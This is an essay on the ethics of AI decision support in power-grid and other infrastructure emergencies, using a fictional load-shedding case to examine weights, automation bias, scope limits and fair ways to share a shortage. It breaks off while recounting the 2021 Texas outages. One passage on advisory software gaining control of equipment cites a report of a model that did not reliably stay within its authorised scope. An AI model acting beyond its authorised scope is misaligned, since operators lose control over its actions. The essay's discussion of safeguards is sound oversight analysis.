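# The Ethics of AI Decision Support in Critical-Infrastructure Emergencies

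## What the systems do and why their advice raises ethical questions

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as electricity, water, transport and communications, whose failure endangers lives or the functioning of society. People run these systems from control rooms and dispatch centres, and when something goes wrong they have to decide quickly who keeps power, which trains run or where an ambulance goes first. Some now have AI software that suggests what to do. This advice raises ethical questions about what the software should be allowed to suggest, whose interests its suggestions favour, and who is accountable for the result when someone acts on them.

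A decision support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person, who then decides. The operator is the person in the control room or dispatch centre who makes the decision. A tactical decision is a choice, made within minutes or hours, about how to use the available resources. The term excludes long-term planning, such as whether to build another power line, and the action of automatic protection devices, which disconnect faulty equipment in fractions of a second.

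SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises. An emergency is an imminent, serious situation of a kind that recurs often enough for professionals to prepare for it. In a crisis, people perceive a severe threat to the basic values or functioning of a society and have to respond at once under deep uncertainty. When a storm brings down a power line, the grid company faces an emergency, which can become a crisis if the failure spreads to hospitals, water pumps and telephone masts.

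### Ten minutes in a fictional control room

A fictional company runs a regional electricity grid. On a January evening, a fault puts one of its high-voltage lines out of service. The current shifts to a second line and overloads it. That line heats up and expands, and after ten minutes its protection system will disconnect it. The current would then shift again, other lines might overload, and the whole region could lose power.

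The decision support system recommends load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Cutting 60 MW for four hours in either of two areas would be enough, and the system ranks cutting North above cutting South. North has about 40,000 households, many in older, poorly insulated flats. South has about 20,000 households and an industrial estate, where a sudden stop is expensive. Either cut would relieve the line equally well and withhold the same 240 MWh, so there is no electrical engineering reason to choose one area over the other.

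Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, use the term Last Time To Decide for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. If the deadline is ten minutes away and the phone calls and switching take three, the operator must decide by minute seven. If the software takes two minutes to compute its recommendation, she has five left to judge it.

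### Where values enter the calculation

These systems produce recommendations in steps, from measurements to estimates, then forecasts, and finally a ranked list. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same sequence, in which the software assesses the present situation, forecasts what comes next and offers recommendations to the operator. People make value judgements at every step, often without calling them that.

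The systems start with measurements of currents, voltages and switch positions, which someone chose in advance as worth recording. The sensors in the example record megawatts at each substation and nothing about the people supplied, so their data cannot distinguish a flat where someone depends on a home ventilator from an empty one. SAPEA gives a similar example from disaster response, where a satellite image can show how far a flood extends but not how many people it has trapped without safe drinking water.

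Grid measurements arrive late, contradict each other or go missing, so software combines them with a model of the network to estimate the grid's actual state. An engineer has to set how far a reading can differ from the estimate before the software rejects it. If the limit is too tight, the software discards the first sign of a second fault, while a limit that is too loose causes false alarms that use up the operator's attention. The right setting depends on how bad each kind of error would be for the people affected, though engineers would probably call the choice tuning.

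The next step is to forecast the region's electricity use over the coming four hours. Mussi and colleagues describe a trade-off in grid operation between the impact of an event and its probability. A company that plans for an average evening cuts off fewer customers but keeps a smaller safety margin. If it plans for an unusually cold evening, it cuts off more people to protect everyone else from a larger blackout. Statistics can estimate how likely each outcome is, but they can't determine how cautious the company should be.

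The system next generates a list of candidate actions, and the important choice is which actions to include. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a study by Great Britain's National Energy System Operator of software that reroutes power by reconfiguring the network, explains that developers define the permitted actions and may restrict them further to keep the calculation manageable. Operators will never see an option that nobody programmed. If the list omits asking the factories in South to reduce their demand, or alternating the cut between the two areas, the decision looks like a simple choice between North and South.

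The software must also check whether each candidate works. NESO reports that a simplified power-flow calculation usually comes within 1 to 2 per cent of the full one, though the error can reach about 25 per cent. The full calculation takes 18 times as long on a network of NESO's size. As the Last Time To Decide approaches, a company has to choose between an early answer and a more reliable one.

The value judgement is easiest to see when a system ranks options. A typical system multiplies each harm an option would cause by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the option with the lowest total first. NESO notes that the weights are subjective. Suppose the example system counts only households without power and money lost by firms. Cutting North costs firms €0.4 million and cutting South costs them €1.5 million. Choosing North therefore saves firms €1.1 million but leaves 20,000 more households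 without power, a saving of €55 per extra household. The system ranks North first only if its weights treat four hours without power on a January evening as a harm of less than €55 per household. Somebody chose those weights, perhaps a contractor two years ago, but the operator sees only that North is ranked first.

She then makes her own choice, and she may know things that are missing from the data, such as that many of the older flats in North have electric heating. She also has to decide how much evidence she needs before rejecting the first-ranked option. People tend to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, which researchers call automation bias, so the order of the list can influence her even though she is free to ignore it.

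### Four kinds of software

An optimiser searches through possible actions using an explicit model of the grid and an explicit objective, such as the lowest cost or the smallest overload. The company can at least read the weights in the objective and argue about them. An optimiser fails when the objective leaves out something important, when the model no longer matches the grid, or when the answer comes too late. NESO found no product of this type that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. Its study also warns that the best set of switching actions works only as a whole, and that the calculated benefit does not indicate what carrying out part of the set would achieve.

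Learned predictors avoid most of that calculation. Developers train them on past or simulated cases, and the trained models then estimate a result almost at once. Some predict demand. Others, trained on the output of older optimisers, predict a good network configuration without solving the underlying equations again. This speed is attractive in an emergency, but the weaknesses NESO lists for learning methods are a problem there: they cope badly with changes to the network, lose accuracy on unfamiliar data and are hard to interpret. A grid that has just lost a major line has changed, and it may resemble little in the training data.

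A reinforcement-learning agent learns its strategy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where it receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. The reward determines which outcomes the agent pursues, so if the designers reward only delivered megawatts, it may learn to cut power to the same badly connected district every time. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* similarly warns that AI in general might divert power from older, less efficient homes if doing so improved the grid's performance. Mussi and colleagues add that reinforcement learning still struggles with very large networks.

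Language-model assistants produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They can summarise alarms or answer questions about procedures, but they can also "hallucinate", meaning they produce fluent statements that are false. An optimiser's mistake may show up as an implausible number, whereas an assistant might cite, in good technical prose, a switching rule the company never wrote. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes an attempt to remedy this by combining such models with explicit knowledge of how electricity flows.

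Good advice to one control room can also cause problems for neighbouring ones. In thousands of simulations of a power grid, RAND researchers found that the whole grid's performance began to decline as more operators used AI. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand what their neighbours were doing. These were simulations, but they suggest that testing a system in a single control room could miss some of its effects.

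### Who acts, and what is in use

A human-in-the-loop system needs a person to approve each action, while a human-on-the-loop system acts as a person watches and can step in. European grids now have working examples of both.

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. Its GridOptions tool suggests several ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied the tool's eight users, all senior operators, in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. They explain that the human makes every decision and carries it out, and they describe the deployment of such tools in grid control rooms as still in its infancy.

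Operators at the Swiss grid company now supervise software that does a task they used to do themselves. Swissgrid (2026) describes a tool that at first only recommended how to use control energy, the reserve power that balances supply and demand. Operators were sceptical and short of time, and hardly used it. The company brought in interns to increase its use, and between January and May 2025 it put a fully automatic version into operation. The software now activates the reserves itself, and operators regularly check the results. This is routine balancing and does not involve choosing which district to cut off, but the company automated the task even though operators had hardly used the tool when it only gave advice.

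Network optimisers have spread more widely. NESO counted partly developed or operational optimisers at 13 transmission companies, with savings of up to $100 million, but concluded that current products are still limited to test environments or minor support for control rooms. Most development is for planning within the day or between days, and a support team usually has to run the simulations and advise the operators.

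In rail, Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that Swiss Federal Railways uses a control system with live traffic monitoring and dynamic routing options. Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant, while newer methods, in which many reinforcement-learning agents reroute trains together, are still used only in simulators. In air traffic control, one central task is deciding when to split or merge sectors of airspace. Mussi and colleagues write that, as of 2025, supervisors alone made this decision, with no integrated tool. The designs under study range from "management by consent", in which the AI acts after a human agrees, to full automation that people can revise only afterwards. There is less evidence on emergency dispatch. SAPEA mentions that AI can support the handling of medical emergency calls, but it chose to set out principles rather than assess individual products.

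Several well-publicised projects are still prototypes or research:

- In Great Britain, NESO's *The Volta programme* describes work on AI for instructing power stations and batteries, with system designs and an interface mock-up among its planned results.
- The US laboratory PNNL and Amazon Web Services are to test language models with added physical knowledge in a research control centre, according to AZoM. One possible use is deciding on power shutoffs during wildfires.
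- The US government's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to support grid operators in real time, as Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports. One award, worth $14.2 million, pays for a three-year project to build a general AI model of the grid, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*.

The fictional control room is therefore somewhat ahead of documented practice. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) watched TenneT operators reason aloud and found that uncertainty falls and time pressure rises as real time approaches. They propose a tool for sudden outages that would let the operator pick a region, set a limit of under five minutes and ask for a plan. The industry also has no common method yet for judging when a tool is ready. T&D World's *EPRI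 Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the research institute EPRI and more than 25 organisations have only begun to build one for assessing AI before critical use.

### Why urgency changes the problem

General guidelines for trustworthy AI ask for systems that are explainable, accountable, transparent and fair. Tina Comes, who studies crisis decisions at the German Aerospace Center and TU Delft, argues that these demands only partly cover crises, because crises are both urgent and complex. In ordinary planning, people take longer over decisions when the effects are more far-reaching and uncertain. A city may spend years on a flood barrier. In a crisis, people must make decisions with equally far-reaching effects in hours or minutes, and they cannot wait for better information.

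Time pressure also changes the people who decide. Comes argues that they concentrate on what is near and immediate and lose sight of who will bear the consequences later. She also points to evidence that their values can shift, with people in a hurry preferring equal outcomes to efficient ones. Weights that a company set in advance won't shift to match. It isn't clear that they should, since a hurried preference isn't obviously a better one.

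Comes mainly objects that the guidelines seem to assume an organisation can honour all their principles at once. When only five minutes remain, an explanation that takes three minutes to read leaves two minutes to act. Designers of human-centred AI recommend small, reversible steps, but nobody can reverse a power cut for a patient whose ventilator battery has run out. There is also no agreed way to put the principles that guide crisis response, such as humanity and solidarity, into a form an algorithm can compute. Comes therefore wants organisations to decide in advance which principles come first and when others may give way.

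Comes's argument is conceptual and draws mainly on large disasters in which police, volunteers and residents improvise side by side. Her point about shifting roles matters less in a grid control room, where, as Mussi and colleagues note, operating rules name a lead operator beforehand. But what she says about scarce time and conflicting principles applies almost unchanged, since the choice between North and South involves both. SAPEA reaches a compatible conclusion, that AI does well at standardised, data-heavy tasks but is not yet well suited to new situations or moral trade-offs. However, Comes chaired the group that wrote the SAPEA report, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

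### The harm done by delay

An operator without the software also makes mistakes that harm people. Swissgrid describes specialists who have all the necessary data but often lack the time to analyse them. If the operator in the example is still testing options by hand at minute seven, she has missed the last moment to act. The people who then lose power are harmed by delay, just as others might be harmed by bad advice. Harm from delay is harder to identify, because investigators can find a faulty recommendation in the log but not a better one that nobody computed.

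The fair comparison is therefore between the decisions an operator makes with the system's advice and those she would have made alone. The advice helps when it corrects a bad decision she would have made, and it harms when it misleads her into abandoning a good one. If the system corrects her 12 times and misleads her 5 times over 100 such emergencies, she makes seven fewer bad decisions. That is a serious moral reason to use the system, provided that the errors it introduces are no worse than those it prevents.

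Those figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Viebahn and colleagues did not test GridOptions with poor recommendations, so their favourable results can't show how often operators would follow bad ones. When RAND modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, AI that trimmed heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. But that software adjusts demand directly, so the results give reason to expect fewer emergencies and provide little evidence about advice given during one.

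The people harmed by the 5 misleading recommendations are mostly not the people helped by the 12 corrections, so even a net benefit does not resolve their complaint. They can ask why the ranking put their street first, but the operator followed the advice in good faith and the designers did not know about the street. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible in such a case, and call this a responsibility gap.

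## Deciding which decisions the system may advise on

A company can prevent some of these complaints by deciding, before any emergency, which questions its software may answer. Nobody at the fictional company did that. Its system ranks districts for load shedding because the developers could make it do so.

### Writing down the limits

Makers of automated cars already define an operational design domain, the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which they designed the car to drive itself. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) argues that a list of technical conditions is not enough. It calls for a moral operational design domain, the stated set of situations in which people may use an AI system, limited by what the system ought to do as well as by what it can do. The paper presents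 this as one requirement of meaningful human control, under which a system responds to human reasons and someone who understands it can answer for what it does.

A hammer can be used as a weapon but should only be used to hit nails. The difference between possible and proper use is less obvious in grid software. A power company could use its records to predict which districts will complain least about power cuts. Ranking districts for cuts on that basis would reduce complaints, but it would also cut power to people who have learned that complaining doesn't help.

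To write a moral operational design domain, designers first describe the setting, including the equipment, the people and the relations between them. They then look for the moral reasons at stake by studying earlier cases and holding interviews and workshops. For a car, these reasons might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, and they can conflict. Lastly, the designers have to build the limits into the software. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, and flight envelope protection, which blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond its operating limits.

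An entry for load shedding might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> The system may compare areas for a power cut of up to 100 MW if its measurements are less than one minute old, engineers have tested it on the present network configuration, and at least four minutes remain before the Last Time To Decide. It may show how many people each cut would affect, for how long and at what cost. It may not use payment or complaint records, or consider any site on the protected list. The duty manager can suspend this permission, but only the board can widen it.

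The four-minute minimum follows from another of the paper's requirements, that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves her in charge when she can no longer control it. Likewise, an operator who must approve a ranking needs enough time to judge it.

Software can check how old a measurement is, but it has no sensor for unfairness. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundaries will remain unclear, because people disagree and much of what matters is hard to measure. They therefore want people to decide when to depart from the written limits, and to be free to rule out AI in a particular setting. Their proposal grew out of discussions among engineers, philosophers and designers, and its worked examples are automated cars and hiring. It could plausibly be useful in a control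 room, but it is untested there.

### Where SAPEA would not use AI

SAPEA recommends the same device for crisis management and also names the kinds of work it would keep away from AI. It reports that AI suits data-heavy tasks and performs best on hazards that recur often in similar settings. For example, AI models have outperformed the best conventional ones at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones, and image-recognition software can assess damaged infrastructure in near real time. When conditions drift away from the training data, the models do worse and tend to be overconfident. SAPEA suggests combining them with conventional forecasts, which often fail in different cases.

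It considers AI inadequate for four kinds of work:

- Moral decisions and trade-offs. The values are abstract and hard to formalise, AI cannot take part in democratic deliberation about them, and it may have no mandate to support such decisions.
- Decisions that depend on local context. Software trained on one region, or on pooled data, may give inappropriate advice somewhere else.
- Unprecedented crises. Training data do not exist, and people may have to redefine the problem when their first approach fails.
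- Building trust and relationships. SAPEA thinks this takes emotional intelligence, cultural sensitivity and diplomacy.

The list comes from research comparing what people and machines each do better, so much of it describes what software could do at the time of writing. SAPEA also found no evidence yet on how much human control different uses of AI in crises require.

*Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025) is a statement by the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, who advise the European Commission, and accompanies SAPEA's review. According to SAPEA, the Advisors want a risk assessment that compares AI tools with the other options for each use, and an inventory of tools, particularly those already in service. They also ask organisations to consider the opportunity cost whenever they turn to AI. For the infrastructure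 company, this means that a tool should be compared with more than an unaided operator. A load-shedding optimiser might outperform that operator and still be a worse use of money than a second operator on winter evenings, or a printed list of areas to cut in turn.

### May software weigh one harm against another?

Taken literally, excluding moral trade-offs would rule out the system in the example, since choosing between North and South means weighing warm homes against firms' money. It would also rule out optimisers that balance several objectives when deciding, for instance, where to place facilities, even though SAPEA itself counts these tools among AI's strengths. The exclusion must mean something narrower, which the arguments for it help to clarify.

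One argument against letting the software advise on such trade-offs is that it isn't competent to make them. The software in the example doesn't know who depends on a ventilator, and SAPEA cites fundamental criticisms of attempts to build machines that make moral decisions. But an operator with five minutes left may also make bad trade-offs. Comes's evidence that people's values shift under time pressure applies to her, and she doesn't know where the ventilators are either. So the argument depends on whether she decides better with the software or without it, and it could be either. Her weakness under pressure doesn't automatically favour AI, because a rule that people wrote calmly beforehand might help her just as much.

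The argument from legitimacy is that the people who lose electricity never gave the software authority over them. They can't vote the software out, but they can't vote out the operator either, and she has no time for a public consultation five minutes into an emergency. Her authority comes from rules that the company and its regulator accept. The software's choice and the operator's would both be more legitimate if someone entitled to set the priority between households and firms had done so beforehand, in a form that residents could contest. The objection is therefore strong when a contractor picked the software's weights, but much weaker when an accountable body approved them.

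Other values are hard to state formally. SAPEA describes a comparison of two methods for scoring the social vulnerability of communes in Burkina Faso. One used theory to select and combine indicators, while the other derived the pattern statistically from the data. Both used the same datasets, but many of the communes that scored as most vulnerable on the first method were among the least vulnerable on the second. Researchers had no direct measure of vulnerability to show which method was right. Similarly, two suppliers could sell the fictional company software that "protects the vulnerable", and the two products could recommend cutting off different districts.

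Every ranking of districts weighs some people's losses against others', whether it comes from an optimiser, a printed rota or an operator's instinct, so the company can't avoid the trade-off by switching the software off. Leaving vulnerability out of the ranking gives it a weight of zero. The system in the example values four hours without power at less than €55 per household, and people can at least dispute that number once they know it.

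Adding up weighted harms may not be the right way to trade savings to firms against danger to patients at home. Some people believe that no saving to firms could justify endangering a patient. A weighted sum can't represent that belief, since a large enough saving will always outweigh the danger. The company would have to program it as a fixed limit, and somebody would have to decide which dangers qualify.

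These arguments support a narrower exclusion than SAPEA's wording. Software should not decide how much each person's interests count. It may calculate how each option would affect people and rank the options by priorities that accountable people have approved. Until they approve priorities, the company should let it show the consequences for North and South without ranking one above the other.

### What better models would change

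The case for excluding unprecedented crises is already weakening. SAPEA itself reports advances in predicting rare tropical cyclones and in transferring what a model has learned to new contexts. The harder problem is that a company can't measure in advance how well a model will handle an event with no precedent. Even if the model would do well, the company has little evidence for deciding whether to rely on it.

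An optimiser can miss local context partly because its data is incomplete, and even a more capable one can't find a ventilator that no record mentions. A language-model assistant might do better, because the operator could tell it that many flats in North have electric heating. It can also discuss dignity or solidarity in ordinary words, which weakens the objection that values are hard to formalise. People would still disagree about those values, though, and being more articulate doesn't give the assistant any more right to settle the disagreement.

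SAPEA worries that people who routinely hand hard choices to software may lose practice in making them, which it calls moral deskilling. This concern grows as models improve, because an assistant that is usually right gives an operator fewer reasons to think a case through herself, so she may be out of practice when it fails.

SAPEA also reports that some researchers expect language models will always hallucinate. It adds that training on human feedback can narrow the range of their answers and make them too eager to please, both of which are dangerous when the unlikely scenario is the one that matters. SAPEA relies on general findings because, it says, the literature on the use of these models in crises is sparse. The studies it cites date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish how often a model on sale in late 2026 makes these errors. The company could test for these faults. It could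 replay past incidents, give the assistant a false premise, such as the wrong position of a switch, and count how often the assistant corrects the operator. It could also ask for possible causes of an alarm and check whether the assistant ever lists the true but unlikely one.

### Clear scope and changed conditions

Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre for security and emerging technology, offers more practical criteria. It wrote them for military commanders, who decide under worse conditions than a grid company usually faces and against an enemy who may feed them false data, but much of the advice still applies. CSET asks whether the system's scope is well defined and whether users understand it. It warns that flexible systems without clear uses can confuse operators and invite misuse. That warning applies to a general assistant that answers any question an operator types.

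CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from those that involve human interactions, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. A forecast of a power line's temperature in ten minutes is the first kind, and a forecast of how many households will turn down their heating after a text message is the second, though the same screen may show both to the same number of decimal places.

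CSET's warning about shifts of context is the hardest to heed in an emergency, because the fault that causes the emergency also moves the grid away from the conditions in the training data. CSET wants commanders to specify the time, place and context in which people may use AI. A company that allows advice only on configurations it has tested must therefore test the grid with lines out of service. If it has 50 high-voltage lines, there are 50 ways to lose one and 1,225 ways to lose two, which a simulator can work through. There are 19,600 ways to lose three. At some point the company has to stop testing, and it should not let the system advise on configurations beyond that point.

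### When the neighbours use AI as well

A system can stay within its scope in one control room and still contribute to trouble across the grid. The RAND simulations mentioned earlier bear on this. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), the working paper behind them, describes their design. The "operators" are firms that generate power and firms that buy it for groups of customers. At each step, one randomly selected firm chooses how much to generate or consume. Each firm pursues its own payoff but incurs a large penalty if total supply and demand don't match. Overall performance is the buyers' total benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty.

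Firms usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that a firm picks option *a* is

Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* · *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* · *u*(*b*)),

where *u* is the payoff, *T* sets how strongly the firm favours high payoffs, and the sum runs over every option *b* open to it. If an option's value of *T* · *u* is 2 below that of the best option, the firm picks it about 14 per cent as often. The researchers let firms with AI choose from all possible options, while firms without AI could choose only options close to their current one. They tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-enabled firms of each type, and six of one type alone, with 50 runs of 1,000 steps for every setting.

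The best possible performance in this model is about zero. With one AI-enabled firm of each type, performance rose slowly and finished at about −15,000 on average. With more AI-enabled firms, performance rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a stable state near −4.5 million and rarely recovered. The paper is inconsistent about the number of firms at which these collapses begin, since it treats both three and six of each type as the stable case.

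RAND's popular summary stresses that operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves, but in the paper these operators steady the system. This is because a firm with a short list of options can make only small mistakes, which the next firm can correct, while a firm with the full list may make one too large for anyone to offset. Overall performance did not decline in this way when the researchers gave AI-enabled firms faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger tendency to pick the best option.

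Tapia and colleagues are cautious about generalizing this result. Their paper had no formal peer review, they could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and their grid does not include overloaded power lines or failures that spread. "AI" in their model also means only a longer list of options and occasional bad choices, and better software might make fewer bad choices. The result is a reason to ask neighbouring companies what they use and to limit how large a change the software may recommend in one step. However, when the researchers restricted AI-enabled firms to nearby options and left them their other advantages, the system was stable but settled at about −970,000, far below the result with a single AI-enabled firm of each type.

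### When an adviser can operate the equipment

So far the software has only produced messages, and nothing could happen without the operator. If the company lets it open a circuit breaker through a direct connection, her approval becomes a rule that the software has to follow, and a fault in the software can cut off power to a district while she is still reading. It is then no longer only an adviser, even if the program and the screen haven't changed.

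Smaller changes have the same effect. If a recommendation takes effect after 60 seconds unless the operator cancels it, she has moved from being in the loop, where she approves each action, to being on the loop, where she can only veto it. If she is interrupted and doesn't cancel in time, her silence is treated as consent. An assistant that can message power stations, change alarm limits or edit the switching schedule also alters what happens on the grid, even if it never operates a breaker.

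Software instructed to ask before acting may not always do so. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A connection that carries measurements out of the control system but no commands back in is a stronger safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the software's behaviour. A company may have good reasons to let software act, as Swissgrid did for routine balancing. It should then approve the software as automation, under a separate entry, and not let advisory software gain that ability through an update.

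### Sorting six decisions

The fictional company can now go through the decisions its operator may face that evening. "Advise" means the software may recommend an option. "Inform only" means it may show facts and consequences without ranking the options, and "exclude" means it must not consider the option.

| Decision | Permission | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many megawatts to cut | Advise | Engineers can check the answer with a power-flow calculation |
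| Which lines to switch so that nobody loses power | Advise | The effects follow physical laws, and the operator can usually reverse them |
| Whether to cut North or South | Inform only | Nobody entitled to do so has approved the weights |
| Where to send the only mobile generator | Inform only | The answer depends on local facts, such as whether a care home's own generator works |
| Whether to ask the neighbouring grid company for help | Inform only | Software can calculate how much power would help, but the neighbour has to trust the person who asks |
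| Whether to cut off a hospital on the protected list | Exclude | Patients could die, and the company has authorised no trade-off against their lives |

The two "advise" rows still need conditions. The number of megawatts depends on a safety margin, which the company has to choose because it reflects how much risk of a wider blackout people should bear. For switching, the software should run the full calculation before it recommends anything, because NESO found that the quick one can be wrong by about 25 per cent. It should also leave out any option that would shift more power onto a neighbour's lines than the two companies have agreed.

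Some conditions should suspend the whole table. If the operator suspects that someone has tampered with the measurements, the facts the software reports are no more reliable than its recommendations. The same applies once the grid has lost more lines than the company ever tested for.

The exclusion in the hospital row could do the most harm. If every permitted option fails, the excluded one might be the only way to save the region, and the software will have nothing to recommend. It should then report at once that no permitted option works, so that the operator and the duty manager can phone the hospital and decide. They will lose minutes that a fuller search might have saved. The company could reasonably choose a different limit, for example by letting the software show how long the hospital's backup supply would last.

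The operator will probably most want a recommendation on the choice between North and South, where the table gives her none. That row can move to "advise" once people with the authority to decide have settled how to weigh four hours without heating against a stopped production line.

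## Setting the priorities before the emergency

Before the next winter, the fictional company's board sets out to decide how its software should choose between areas. The planners prepare an exercise that again requires cutting 60 MW for four hours, but they change the other figures so that board members can't simply protect the streets they know. The areas keep their names, but most of the firms are now in North.

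| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| People who depend on medical equipment at home | 40 | 200 |
| Average loss for each kWh not supplied | €20 | €8 |

The loss per kWh covers lost production and spoiled goods, plus what households told a survey they would pay to avoid a power cut.

### Writing the choice as a formula

The weighted sum of harms that an optimiser minimises is called its objective function. A simple one for load shedding is

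minimise Σ (*a* · *vᵢ* · *Eᵢ* + *b* · *nᵢ* · *hᵢ* + *c* · *mᵢ* · *hᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the areas *i*. For each area, *E* is the energy withheld in kWh, *v* the loss per kWh, *h* the number of hours without power, *n* the number of people and *m* the number on medical equipment. The software may only consider options that satisfy a power-balance constraint at every moment:

power the grid can deliver = total demand − total power cut.

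In the exercise, the grid can deliver 60 MW less than customers want, so the cuts must add up to 60 MW throughout the four hours. The constraint determines how much to cut, and engineers can check it. It doesn't determine whose power to cut. That depends on the three weights:

- *a* is the importance of a euro of loss. Setting it to 1 lets the company express the other weights in euros, but it also treats a euro lost by a supermarket chain as equal to a euro lost by a pensioner.
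- *b* is the importance of sparing one person an hour without power, beyond what the survey already captured. If the company sets it to zero, discomfort matters only as far as people would pay to avoid it. If it sets it too high, it counts the same discomfort twice.
- *c* is the extra importance of an hour in which someone's medical equipment has no mains supply.

Suppose the company counts only money, so that *b* and *c* are zero. Cutting 60 MW for four hours withholds 240,000 kWh, which costs €4.8 million in North and €1.92 million in South. The software then recommends cutting South. A company that wants to cut off the fewest people, or the fewest people on medical equipment, would cut North.

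| Option | Economic loss | People cut off | Person-hours without power | People on medical equipment cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North for four hours | €4.8 million | 20,000 | 80,000 | 40 |
| South for four hours | €1.92 million | 40,000 | 160,000 | 200 |
| Two hours each | €3.36 million | 60,000 | 120,000 | 240 |

Cutting North costs €2.88 million more than cutting South but spares 80,000 person-hours of outage, including 640 for people on medical equipment. If *c* is zero, the software switches to North once *b* exceeds €36 per person per hour. If *b* is zero, it switches once *c* exceeds €4,500 per patient per hour. A board member may feel strongly that patients matter more than money without ever having considered whether sparing one patient an hour of outage is worth more than €4,500, but the software will apply some figure even if she hasn't.

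The form of the formula matters as much as the weights. Because this formula multiplies every harm by the number of hours, the harm score for sharing the cut, at two hours each, is exactly the average of the scores for the two four-hour cuts. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers it comes from, so the formula will never rank sharing ahead of both alternatives, whatever the weights.

In reality, the fourth hour in a cold flat is worse than the first. If economic losses grew with the square of the hours, still in a ratio of 20 to 8 between North and South, cutting North for about 1 hour 9 minutes and South for 2 hours 51 minutes would minimise the total. If the batteries in medical equipment last three hours, a four-hour cut leaves 40 people in North or 200 in South without working equipment. Cutting both areas for two hours each affects all 240 people, but nobody's battery runs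 out. The equal split may therefore be the safest option, even though it looks worst in the last column of the table.

### Four rules for sharing a shortage

The first candidate is to minimise total harm. Its supporters argue that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that a company that rejects the option with the least total harm is choosing to let more harm happen. The principle doesn't automatically favour cutting South, because money is only a stand-in for welfare, and twenty thousand extra people in the cold might well be a greater harm than €2.88 million in lost production. The objection is that enough small harms can outweigh a grave one.

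Measuring harm by willingness to pay also disadvantages poorer households. Suppose two households dread a power cut equally, and each would pay 1 per cent of its monthly income to avoid it. If one has €8,000 a month and the other €1,500, they would pay €80 and €15, and the software would treat the richer household's discomfort as more than five times as important. Across a region, it will tend to cut power to poorer areas, even without any data on income.

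Economists can reply that the savings from the cheaper cut could compensate the people who bear it. Cutting South saves €2.88 million, or €72 for each person there. This is a good reply only if the company pays them the €72 instead of leaving the money with the firms in North, and no payment makes up for a death. The company could also use one value for all households and keep separate estimates for firms, whose losses depend less on how rich anyone is.

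A second rule gives priority to the people who are worst off, on the grounds that an hour of heating matters more to someone who is already ill or cold than to someone who is comfortable, even if both would enjoy it equally. In a strict version, the worst off always come first, so the company would cut power to North to spare a single patient, however much the firms lost. In a milder version, the worst off get extra weight, so the board must again choose *c*. In either version, the board must decide whether "worst off" means the sickest people, the poorest, or those who would be in the worst position after four hours without power, since these may be different people in South.

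The argument for equal turns is that nobody in either area has done anything to deserve losing power, so everyone has the same claim to it, and a shortage that can be divided by time should be. A rota also needs no data on who is vulnerable, which makes it hard to influence by lobbying and easy to check afterwards. One objection is that it costs €1.44 million more than cutting South alone. A stronger objection is that the same hours without power harm some people more than others. E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* quotes Robert Bullard, a professor at Texas Southern University: "In predominantly Black neighborhoods, when the lights go out there are more sick people."

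The last rule is to protect vital services first. A hospital or a water pumping station serves people in both areas, so keeping it running isn't favouritism towards the district it stands in. This is probably the least controversial of the four rules, and a company can combine it with any of the others. It is hard to decide which services are vital, as became clear in Texas in 2021.

### Texas, February 2021

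In the early hours of 15 February 2021, power stations across Texas failed in extreme cold. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered load shedding, but generators kept failing. At one point its operators had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole system. Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW.

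More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central* (2021), a joint report by the US energy regulator FERC and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

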